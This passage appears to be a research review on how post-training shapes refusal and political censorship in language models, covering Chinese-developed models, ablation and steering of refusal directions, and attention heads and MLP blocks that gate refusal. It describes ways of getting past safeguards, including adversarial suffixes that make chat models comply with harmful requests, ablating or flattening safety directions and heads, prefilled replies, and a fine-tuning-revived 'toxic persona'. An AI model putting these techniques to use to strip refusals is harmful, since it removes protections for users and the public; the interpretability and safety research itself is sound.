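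Some internal evidence fits this account. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They also cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined how narrow fine-tuning, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In these misbehaving versions of GPT-4o, a feature for a "toxic persona" became more active. Misbehaviour increased when the researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Alignment training had evidently not removed the toxic persona from GPT-4o, since a little fine-tuning on another subject could bring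 it back.

Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, current methods would overstate how much post-trained models reuse features from pretraining.

Persona selection and routing both predict that knowledge survives post-training, so recovering a suppressed fact can't distinguish them. They make different predictions about how far the effects of training on one topic should spread. If post-training installs a link from topic A to refusal, answers about topic B should change only to the extent that the network treats B as similar to A. If post-training selects a cautious character, refusals should increase wherever that character would be cautious, and the assistant's tone and opinions should shift too. An experimenter could train a pretrained model to refuse topic A while rewarding frank answers about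 an equally controversial topic B. Routing could easily fit both sets of examples, but few characters would refuse one topic and speak frankly about the other.

The accounts also differ on whether the speaker matters. A link from a dangerous topic to refusal should work in any text, while a cautious assistant character should mainly affect the assistant's own turns. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, the model always changed the subject. This favours a link that depends on content, although the assistant character might also influence text outside its own turns.

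A second experiment suggests that post-training can change what a model predicts outside the assistant's turns, in a way that depends on the assistant's preferences as well as on the topic. In a message written as the user, a coin toss would decide whether the assistant received a task it usually prefers or one it usually avoids, such as planning to poison a city's water. When asked to continue the message, Claude gave the outcome leading to the preferred task a much higher probability across 50 variants. The pretrained version of the same model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

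Results on the opening words of an answer fit both the routing and persona accounts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that make a chat model begin its reply with a phrase like "Sure, here's", and found strange strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain that a reply that begins this way most probably continues as one from an assistant who complies. On the routing account, the string would block the link to refusal at the first few tokens, and nothing later would restore it. Measuring the harm signal and the persona features at each token of such a reply could help separate the two explanations, since only the persona account requires the persona to change.

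Persona selection is hard to refute from behaviour alone, because it allows the character to vary with context. A model that is open in English and evasive in Chinese could be playing two characters. Marks and colleagues also accept that post-training may add a "content filter" on top of the characters, which would be a route in Frank's sense. They use "router" differently, for a mechanism that chooses which character speaks and need not respond to sensitive topics.

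## Political censorship in Chinese-developed models

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Developers must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes these rules as an extension of the country's internet censorship.

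The rules also make it convenient to test what alignment training does. Researchers know in advance which topics a developer has reason to suppress, and they can compare models that respond very differently to the same question. They can also check answers about the events of June 1989 against the public record, whereas nobody can safely publish a reference answer to a question about building a bomb.

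The test has a serious weakness, though. Censorship has shaped the Chinese-language web for decades, so a model's output may omit a topic because its pretraining text omitted it.

### Nine models that detect the same topics

The routing account comes from Frank's study of nine open models from five developers: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Zhipu, and one each from DeepSeek, OpenBMB and Microsoft. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini serves as a Western comparison.

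Frank used 48 prompts to train probes and find directions. To test behaviour, Frank wrote 32 English prompts on eight topics, at four levels from neutral to provocative, and paired each with a Western parallel. Tiananmen is paired with the Kent State shootings, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. Another 16 prompts, in Chinese, cover the two most provocative levels.

The table gives each model's average probe accuracy on held-out topics at its best layer, and its behaviour on the Chinese prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model rated the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts).

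| Model | Held-out-topic accuracy | Chinese prompts refused | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 2 of 16 | 3.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 3 of 16 | 1.08 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | 4 of 16 | 3.75 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | Not reported | 0 of 16 | 4.38 |
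| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 4 of 16 | 1.83 |

All nine models scored about 1 on the Western parallels, so the slant is specific to China. It has no obvious relation to how well a model detects the topic. Phi matches Qwen2.5 in probe accuracy, but its answers are far more neutral.

The probe scores are slightly too high, because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Averaging over a fixed band of middle and late layers instead makes little difference in six models but lowers GLM-4 to 78.8% and Phi to 83.3%. The test sets were probably twice as large as Frank's list of topics suggests, since Qwen3-8B scored 88% on Xinjiang, which is seven out of eight, but the list shows only four prompts for that topic. Even at twice the listed size, Hong Kong and COVID would have only four prompts each.

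### Slanted answers in place of refusals

People also read 128 Chinese answers, 32 from each of four models. Each set of 32 appears to cover the 16 prompts twice, once normally and once after Frank had ablated an unrelated direction. That ablation did not change the number of propaganda answers. An answer could fall into several categories.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Factual errors |
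|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Counting refusals would rank GLM-4 as the most censored of the four models, although it gave by far the most accurate answers. A second reader agreed well with the first about refusals and propaganda but much less about evasion, so Phi's 59% is uncertain.

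Frank argues that slanted answers have replaced refusals in the Qwen family, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The first table shows refusals falling to zero and slant rising to the maximum across Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026). However, refusals rose before they fell, with counts of 1, 4, 0 and 0 out of 16, and slant was already high in 2024. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that the judge also marked as similar to refusals.

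Frank's wider survey of 46 models shows that small samples can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than their Western parallels when tested with eight prompts of each kind, but the gap was only 9 points with 32 of each. Only four of the 38 models with usable data had gaps above 20 points, and one of those was Amazon's Nova.

The automated judge may exaggerate slant as well. On a separate set of 96 answers, Gemini marked 43 as evading the question in the government's favour, and the human reader agreed on only 14. Human readers confirmed heavy propaganda in Qwen2.5, but nobody checked Qwen3.5's maximum score of 5.00.

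Other studies support the more general claim that censored models often answer rather than refuse. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, but found substantial censorship in the content of its other answers. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The 7-billion-parameter version skipped the reasoning on 75% of politically sensitive prompts, compared with 5% of harmful requests, but refused only 32% of the politically sensitive prompts. The answers it gave without reasoning often followed the government's position.

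Slanted answers fit the routing account, in which a detected topic can lead to several kinds of response. But they are harder to interpret than refusals, because a model could make a false statement about Xinjiang if it never learned a different account. A refusal at least suggests that something is keeping the model from answering.

### Knowledge without any intervention

GLM-Z1 provides some of the clearest evidence that a censored model has kept its knowledge. It answered all 32 English prompts accurately but refused some of the Chinese ones. Nobody altered its weights or activity, so the English answers can't have come from new training data or from activating a dormant pathway.

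GLM-Z1's sibling, GLM-4, gave mostly accurate answers in Chinese, with an average slant of 1.08 against 3.75 for GLM-Z1. This weakens the objection that Chinese prompts may fail to retrieve the facts. Frank describes the two models as having the same architecture but different post-training. If they also started from the same pretrained weights, which Frank doesn't establish, post-training must have produced the difference.

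*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) measured retained knowledge much more thoroughly. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics, kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 for the final tests. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions freely, supplied more than 1,500 facts, and another model verified them. The researchers then asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if correct mentions outnumbered contradictions.

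Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that also accepts images, gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them. The researchers also ruled out knowledge leaking from a Western model through the training examples, since examples generated by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

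The fine-tuning may have worked more by disrupting censorship than by teaching honesty. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, as did filling the prompt with 16 earlier questions and answers, even when these were unrelated to truthfulness. The same technique worked on much larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B, whose generation Frank gives the maximum slant score.

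In one successful method, the researchers wrote a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades a question, then had the model continue as an "Unbiased AI". The model often continued with correct facts, which fits persona selection as well as routing. Qwen3 models could also identify their own false answers nearly as reliably as GPT-4.1-mini could when the researchers presented the answers as another model's work. No method eliminated false answers completely, and the facts that never appeared may be well hidden or unknown to the models.

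### What ablation added in three models

Frank ran ablation experiments to show that the political direction controls censorship. Frank reports that ablating the direction removed censorship and produced accurate answers in GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, but the human coding of the pooled results shows a much smaller change.

| Human rating | Before ablation | After ablating the political direction |
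|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Partly factual | 5 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Evasive in the government's favour | 6 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Confabulated | 5 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a gain of two answers. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12 points between two independent samples of this size. Nearly half the answers were accurate before the intervention, so the experiment adds little evidence that these models know the facts.

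Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals and that ablating unrelated directions, such as one for formality, did not. The comparison is weak because the models refused few of the 48 prompts before ablation. GLM-4 refused five, Phi three and DeepSeek two. Ablating one unrelated direction raised Phi's refusals from three to seven, a larger change than eliminating all three.

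Qwen3-8B refused more often, so it offers a better test. Using a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero. But using a direction computed from all eight topics lowered the refusal rate on the broader prompts by only about 4 points, from 23.6%. Unrelated directions changed this model's refusal rate by at most 2.8 points. Frank suggests that mixing the topics dilutes the signal for each one. If so, the model may link each topic, or Tiananmen in particular, to refusal separately, rather than linking political sensitivity in general to refusal.

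In the original Tiananmen experiment, Frank also used four of the eight test prompts to choose the ablation strength. He repeated the experiment with separate prompts and reports in an appendix that ablation eliminated refusal at every layer. But Qwen3-8B refused none of those ten test prompts before ablation, so the repeat can't show that ablation stops refusals. The model refused one prompt after ablation at two of the six layers.

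All the strengths Frank used on Qwen3-8B reversed the activity along the direction. Frank doesn't report the strengths used on the other three models, so we can't tell whether their results come from removing the signal or from pushing it the other way.

### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

Frank reports that once Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, only one of its 96 responses was accurate. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. Confabulations made up 72% of the responses, with 39% describing the wrong event, 20% giving a wrong date and 14% offering generic filler. Another 19% were garbled.

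Frank's explanation is **entanglement**. The direction that marks a prompt as politically sensitive may also carry the facts that identify the event, so ablating it removes those facts too. In support, Frank notes that ablating a direction for harmful requests in the same model produced no wrong events. But the model had fewer chances to name a wrong event in that test, because 35% of the 48 responses were still refusals and 23% were evasive. None were fully accurate.

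**Damage from the intervention** could produce the same errors even without any entanglement in normal operation. The direction runs from control questions, which concern other subjects, to sensitive ones. Suppose sensitive prompts sit at 3 along this direction and controls average −3. Strength 2 then moves a sensitive prompt to the control average, and strength 8 moves it to −21, seven times as far from zero as that average.

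At strength 2, the intervention therefore makes a question about Tiananmen resemble a question about something else, so we would expect the model to describe another historical event. Reversing the harmful-request direction would not have this effect, because that direction doesn't separate Chinese history from other history. Frank's percentages pool responses across all strengths, including 20, at which the model's text loses coherence. Separate results for each strength, especially 1, would help distinguish entanglement from reversal. If entanglement is the right explanation, the model should already lose the date and place at strength 1, where the direction is removed exactly. If reversal is the cause, the wrong events should appear mainly at higher strengths.

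Or the model's knowledge of the facts may have been **weak or absent**. A model that no longer refuses but knows little about 1989 may invent an answer. Models also do this without any intervention. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, it described him as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Weak knowledge reasonably explains responses that mention Tiananmen but give the wrong year. It explains Pearl Harbor less well, because the prompt names the event.

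Casademunt and colleagues recovered most of the facts from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which suggests that models of this size and family don't generally lack the knowledge. But they didn't test Qwen3-8B. Running their methods on Qwen3-8B without ablation would show whether it had the facts it failed to give. For now, damage from reversal explains the wrong events at least as well as entanglement does, so Frank's conclusion about how this model stores its knowledge is premature.

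### Political refusals and safety refusals

If a model uses one mechanism for everything it declines, removing its refusals of harmful requests should also remove political censorship. Frank compared the political direction with a direction for harmful requests computed from 120 pairs of prompts. The two were almost at right angles in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, with cosines of about 0.05. In GLM-4, the cosine was 0.93 in early layers, but it fell to 0.16 when Frank computed the political direction from a broader set of prompts. The high cosine therefore depended on the original prompts and does not show how GLM-4 treats politics in general.

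García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tested the separation through behaviour in *Refusal Steering*. They computed directions from thousands of prompts and subtracted a small amount of each in several layers at once. Their judge counted state-aligned answers and deflections as refusals, so not every answer was treated as uncensored.

| Model | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
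|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 billion parameters | 92.4%, then 23.8% | 99%, then 99% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, reasoning | 81.5%, then 34.7% | 98%, then 78% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, no reasoning | 89.1%, then 32.7% | 99%, then 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues removed most political refusals from the largest model without affecting safety, but the same method also weakened safety in the small models. They suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways. The method also matters, as using a simpler direction lowered the 80-billion-parameter model's refusal of harmful requests to 81%. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so Frank's low cosines don't guarantee that one can change political refusals without affecting other refusals.

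García-Ferrero and colleagues also found that their direction has sizeable values in many of the model's dimensions, which they take as evidence against a single refusal direction. However, a single direction can have many non-zero entries, as the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does in four dimensions.

They measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were true. This matters because steering can change the position a model takes as well as its willingness to discuss a subject. Cyberey and Evans reversed the direction associated with skipped reasoning in a DeepSeek model and asked it about Taiwan. Without steering, the model defended the One-China principle. At a moderate strength it acknowledged that the question was complicated, and at a higher strength it described Taiwan as an independent nation. We can't tell from the answer at any one strength what the model "really" believes.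 The model's specific list of reasons why Tiananmen is taboo in China is better evidence of retained knowledge.

### Silence that comes from the training data

Some censored answers may result from filtered pretraining data rather than post-training. A model trained on filtered text could lack information about an event even before it is trained to refuse questions about it. Chinese rules require developers to use lawful training data. In 2025, the country's internet regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages.

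Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of them 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu note that an inaccurate answer may reflect either deliberate blocking or sparse knowledge.

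They give two reasons to think training data is not the whole explanation. First, models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text were partly responsible, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Second, the two groups of models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions.

Both arguments are strong against a general effect of Chinese culture or the Chinese web, but weaker against deliberate filtering of the training data, because a developer could remove politically sensitive documents in both languages and keep harmless ones. Filtering alone still doesn't easily explain refusals, since there is no particular reason for a model to refuse to discuss an event that was absent from its training data. Pan and Xu also stress that their comparison is observational and can't establish that regulation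 caused the censorship.

State media can influence a model's answers through training data even when the developer filters nothing. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced state-coordinated media in open training datasets and ran pretraining experiments to test its effect. A model trained on such text might have learned a slanted answer in pretraining and have no accurate answer to withhold.

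A model first trained outside China avoids most of this problem. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama. The method starts a model's reply with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", collects the topics the model lists and checks whether the model refuses questions about them. Llama answered questions on Chinese political topics, such as human rights and sensitive historical events, that the DeepSeek version refused.

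Meta had no reason to filter its pretraining text for the Chinese government, so DeepSeek's fine-tuning must have added the refusals. The fine-tuning didn't remove the information, since the model gave a detailed account of the Tiananmen protests when the researchers started its reasoning about them with "I know that". This is stronger evidence than any comparison between separately pretrained models that the training changed when the concept affects the output, though the researchers can't tell whether DeepSeek added the refusals deliberately.

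Findings about DeepSeek-R1-70B may not fully apply to DeepSeek's own models. Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their tests because it produced falsehoods much less often than the original R1. Its American pretraining may have reduced the slant, in which case pretraining contributes to the slant in R1.

The company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-R1-70B to undo its censorship and answer political questions. When Rager and colleagues stored the model's weights in 8 bits, it refused ten groups of topics that it answered in its normal 16-bit form. Storing weights in fewer bits rounds them, which can erase small changes from training. For example, if the 8-bit format keeps only steps of 0.01, a weight that training moved from 0.500 to 0.503 goes back to 0.50. Rager and colleagues didn't trace the refusals to particular weights, but rounding can't create a link between specific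 topics and refusal. That link must have survived the decensoring, just as knowledge of Tiananmen survived the censorship.

### Could the three-stage scheme be wrong?

Frank's scheme of detection, routing and output describes most of these results well, partly because it is flexible. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes a model's response without affecting detection. When an intervention changes nothing, Frank tends to conclude that post-training installed no route. In a small test of eight gender-stereotyped and eight neutral prompts, ablating the direction did not change the model's behaviour. Frank reads this as detection without routing and says that the scheme predicts it.

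But ablation can also fail because the direction is wrong, a backup component takes over, or the model never showed the behaviour that the ablation was supposed to change. If success indicates a route and failure indicates no route, neither result can count against the scheme.

Frank's main example of detection without routing has the same weakness. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the English prompts and 6.2% of the Chinese ones, and Frank concludes that it detects political content but never acquired a route. But Frank excluded Yi from the main results because of problems with its data, and reports no held-out-topic accuracy for it. The evidence for detection therefore seems to come from probes scored on their training prompts, and such probes can reach 100% accuracy even with random labels. Frank also gives no slant score for Yi, so its answers could be slanted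 even though it rarely refuses. Qwen3.5 refused nothing and still gave heavily slanted answers. GLM-4 is a better example because its held-out detection was good and its Chinese answers were mostly accurate.

A null result is informative only when other evidence shows that the model has a route from recognizing a sensitive topic to refusing. Qwen3-8B refused sensitive questions that it would have answered about other countries, so its responses depend on the topic. If ablating a well-measured signal for political sensitivity doesn't restore its answers, that should count against the claim that the signal triggers the refusals. The eight-topic direction had an effect of only 4 points, which is close to a null result. Separate links between each topic and refusal could reasonably explain this. If so, ablating the direction for one topic should stop refusals on that topic but not on others,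 which experiments could test.

The experiments also don't fully match Frank's definition. The political direction represents the detected concept, so ablating it changes detection itself and can't show that behaviour changes while detection stays intact. To show that, researchers would have to find and cut the link between detection and behaviour, then confirm with a probe that the model still recognises the topic. Frank's follow-up study attempts this with individual attention heads.

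Showing that post-training installs the link requires a comparison with the pretrained model, which Frank doesn't make for any of the Chinese models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer by training pretrained Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other prompts but broke down on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such gap. Post-training evidently changed how Qwen2.5 processes these topics, but the result doesn't show whether it linked them to a new response or changed how the model represents the topics themselves.

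*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Steering the feature had a strong and specific effect on each model's answers. The DeepSeek model is a version of a Qwen model, so the two findings aren't independent. The paper compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rather than with pretrained Qwen, so the comparison can't show when the feature formed. Measuring the feature in the pretrained model would help settle whether post-training created it or gave an existing feature more influence over the answer.

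## The attention heads between recognition and refusal

If post-training links the recognition of a sensitive topic to a refusal, some attention heads or MLP blocks must carry that link. In *How Alignment Routes*, the follow-up to the study of censored models, Frank looked for the link among the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Frank proposes a circuit in which a head in an early or middle layer, the gate, responds to sensitive content, and later heads, the amplifiers, strengthen its signal until the model refuses. Frank has revised the study several times, and claimed much less for this circuit in October 2026 than in May.

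### Four tests for a head

The search begins with output attribution, which Frank runs on all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B to measure each one's direct push towards refusal.

Frank then uses directional intervention to alter one head at a time. On a sensitive prompt, Frank multiplies the part of the head's activity along a chosen direction by −4 (strength 5 in the ablation formula) and checks whether the model's answer to a matched control question becomes more likely. The control for "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is the same question about the Berlin Wall.

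The next step is activation interchange on the ten heads with the largest effects. In this test, a gate should be both necessary and sufficient, while an amplifier should show necessity more than sufficiency.

In the last test, knockout, Frank sets the candidate gate's output to zero and repeats the attribution for a few later heads. If those heads now contribute less to refusal, they depended on the gate.

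### A weak trigger in Qwen3-8B

Head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) ranks 292nd by output attribution on Frank's 120 pairs of political prompts. Yet among the ten heads Frank tested by interchange, it had the strongest combination of necessity (1.13% of the gap between the two prompts) and sufficiency (0.34%). Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times and never got a result as strong, so chance is a poor explanation. Frank didn't test the other 1,142 heads by interchange, so a stronger trigger could be among them.

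A gate head that triggers refusal can rank low by attribution because it acts through other heads. Suppose the gate writes a signal $g = 1$ that has no direct effect on the choice of words, and five later heads each read $g$ and add $2g$ to the push towards refusal. The total push is 10. Attribution assigns none of this to the gate, but removing the gate sets $g$ to 0 and eliminates the whole push.

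L17.H17 is far less decisive than this. Knocking it out weakened five of the six later heads Frank selected. The sixth became stronger, which offset about 30% of the combined loss. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, the knockout reduced the later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5%. Knocking out random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. In the toy example, each later head would then add about 1.8 when the gate didn't fire and about 2.0 when it did.

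The interchange effects are also tiny. Frank's figures imply that moving from the control prompt to the sensitive one makes each token of the control answer about 137 times less likely. Replacing L17.H17's activity on the sensitive prompt with its activity on the control prompt makes each token only about 6% more likely.

It's also uncertain how much the interchange effect has to do with refusal. Automated judges counted only 9 refusals, 8 of them about Tiananmen, among Qwen3-8B's answers to the 120 sensitive prompts. Two human readers counted 22 and 44. The model gave some kind of answer to most prompts, so the effect may mostly reflect the prompts' different subjects.

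Changing the strength of the detected signal gives some evidence that it is linked to refusal. When Frank amplified the direction for political sensitivity at an earlier layer, the refusal rate reached 75% for internal party politics and Xinjiang and 50% for the Great Firewall. The model never refused prompts about Hong Kong or Falun Gong, but gave slanted answers. This pattern fits the suggestion that Qwen3-8B links different topics to refusal separately, though each topic had only eight prompts and automated judges labelled the answers.

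### The same tests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B

The candidate gates in the two smaller models had larger effects.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.4% | 4 of 5, one of them not clearly |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

The exception in Phi is awkward for the theory because it is L16.H13, which Frank identifies as the model's top amplifier. Knocking out the gate slightly increased this head's contribution to refusal. The head may compensate for the missing gate, as backup components do elsewhere, or it may not depend on the gate for its signal.

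Gemma's results also show how the measure can mislead. The attribution of two other heads Frank had selected changed slightly, even though they come before the gate and knocking it out can't affect them. The change comes from the rescaling step at the end of the model, which depends on the whole residual stream, so Frank doesn't count these two heads. The drops in the two heads after the gate were at least four times as large, so rescaling probably doesn't explain them.

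Changing the form of the input also weakened the candidate gates' effects in all three models.

### Do the heads change what the model writes?

The results so far concern probabilities and internal scores. Frank generated 720 answers from Phi-4-mini under six conditions to test whether the heads affect actual refusals. Two people labelled 198 of the answers, 33 per condition, without knowing which condition each came from, and agreed on all but four.

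With no intervention, Phi refused all 33 prompts. Intervening on the gate alone left 32 refusals, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8. Intervening on an older group of 26 heads left 14, so which heads Frank altered seems to matter more than how many. People labelled the responses to 15 prompts both with and without the ten-head intervention. Eleven prompts changed from refusal to an answer, and none changed from an answer to refusal.

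This is the best behavioural evidence in the study, and it supports a distributed mechanism more than a gate, but it has some weaknesses. Frank chose the smaller set of labels after the first reader had read 320 answers, although the selection didn't depend on what the answers said. None of the six conditions altered ten random heads from the same layers, a control that would show whether any disturbance of that size stops refusals. The labels also record only whether Phi refused, not whether the new answers were accurate or even coherent.

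The experiment also doesn't establish that Phi still recognised the prompts as sensitive. Across the interventions, Phi refused less often where a signal separating sensitive prompts from controls had fallen more (a correlation of 0.43). The ten-head intervention may therefore have weakened recognition as well as its link to refusal. Within a single condition, the correlation disappeared (−0.09), so the signal didn't predict which individual prompts Phi would refuse.

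In Gemma's behavioural test, intervening on all the groups of heads together only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count. Gemma's candidate gate is the strongest of the three models' when measured by necessity, so a larger interchange effect doesn't imply more control over what a model writes. Backup heads or MLP blocks could have maintained the refusals.

### From twelve models to three

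In the May version, Frank reported the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in twelve models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from six developers. By October, Frank claimed a full circuit only in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In the other nine, Frank had only screened for candidate heads, without knocking them out or checking the answers.

The screening results justify weakening the claim. For each model, Frank picked the head with the largest sum of necessity and sufficiency, even if one of the two was negative. The head chosen for Llama-3.3-70B has slightly negative sufficiency, so it doesn't meet Frank's own definition of a trigger. It is in layer 26, while another screen of the same model identified a head in layer 77. In Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the chosen head is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to switch on and can't be a gate in the sense the theory requires.

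Frank also dropped the May abstract's statement that a safety-trained capability is "gated by routing, not removed". The evidence was that weakening the detected signal turned refusals of harmful requests into what automated judges labeled "harmful guidance". In October, Frank treats that label as exploratory because people had checked only whether the model refused. They found that the judges had missed many refusals, and correcting for this raised Phi's estimated refusal rate across the whole experiment from 57.9% to 69.7%.

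The capability may well survive alignment training. Arditi and colleagues got relevant answers to harmful requests after removing a single direction, which is better evidence of this than the head experiments. Frank's October results support a narrower claim. In three models, a head in an early or middle layer has a small influence on later heads that push towards refusal, and in one of those models, a group of ten heads has a large influence on whether the model refuses. Frank now describes the gate as an upstream trigger rather than a refusal mechanism in its own right.

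### Safety heads in Llama 2

Earlier work had found single heads with far larger effects. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one head at a time in Llama-2-7b-chat. For each harmful request, they chose the head that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when disabled. Disabling that head raised the share of requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, the share rose from 27% to 55%. Most of Llama 2's 1,024 heads made almost no difference when disabled individually.

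Zhou and colleagues disabled these heads by flattening their attention. A head normally gives some tokens more weight than others. If a prompt has five tokens and the head gives "bomb" 90% of its attention, flattening reduces that to 20%, the same as for every other token. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is an average over the whole prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking a head's output to almost nothing, which did much less damage than flattening. When they chose one to five heads for a whole set of requests, flattening raised the share of harmful requests answered by 58 to 72 percentage points, while shrinking the output raised it by at most 3 points. They conclude that the heads extract crucial information from the prompt, and that redundancy elsewhere can hide a head's importance when its output shrinks.

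But if a model still refuses without a head's output, its refusals don't depend on that head. Flattening could do damage because the head then outputs an unusual average, which may disrupt later layers. The two methods also ranked mostly different heads as important, so the comparison may be between different heads. Deleting the output of the same heads whose flattening breaks refusal would help decide between these explanations.

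Where the safety heads appear to be depends on the method used to find them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads of the same Llama 2 model by how much of their output lies along the refusal direction. Several heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts, whereas the most important head for Zhou and colleagues is in layer 2. The rankings needn't conflict, because ranking by refusal direction, like output attribution, finds heads that carry the signal, while flattening can also find heads that influence it from much earlier layers.

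Huang and colleagues also showed that training affects how concentrated refusal is. Disabling 50 heads in Llama-3-8B made it answer harmful requests that it had refused. They then trained models with random heads switched off at each step, so that refusal couldn't depend on a few particular heads. Disabling the top-ranked heads in these models did less damage to refusal. Refusal therefore doesn't have to be concentrated in a few heads, though ordinary training often concentrates it there.

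Much of what the heads contribute seems to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights in Llama-2-7b-chat with those of the pretrained model, the chat model remained almost as safe. The post-training changes that make this model refuse must therefore be mostly outside the attention weights, and the MLP blocks are the obvious place to look.

### MLP blocks write the refusal

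Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. They converted the residual stream $h$ into a score $z$ for every possible next token, both before and after each attention or MLP update, and calculated

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

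where $R$ is a set of refusal words and $C$ a set of words that begin a compliant answer. A module writes refusal selectively if it raises this number more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For example, an MLP block that raises it by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones gets a score of 2.5.

Selective refusal writing increased after post-training in all 18 pairs of pretrained and chat models for MLP blocks, and in 12 for attention. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLP blocks' positive contribution in the pretrained models and 64% in the chat models. Probes for harmfulness already worked in the pretrained models and did not systematically improve after post-training. The routing account predicts this combination, and comparing each model with its own pretrained version provides a test that Frank's head experiments lack.

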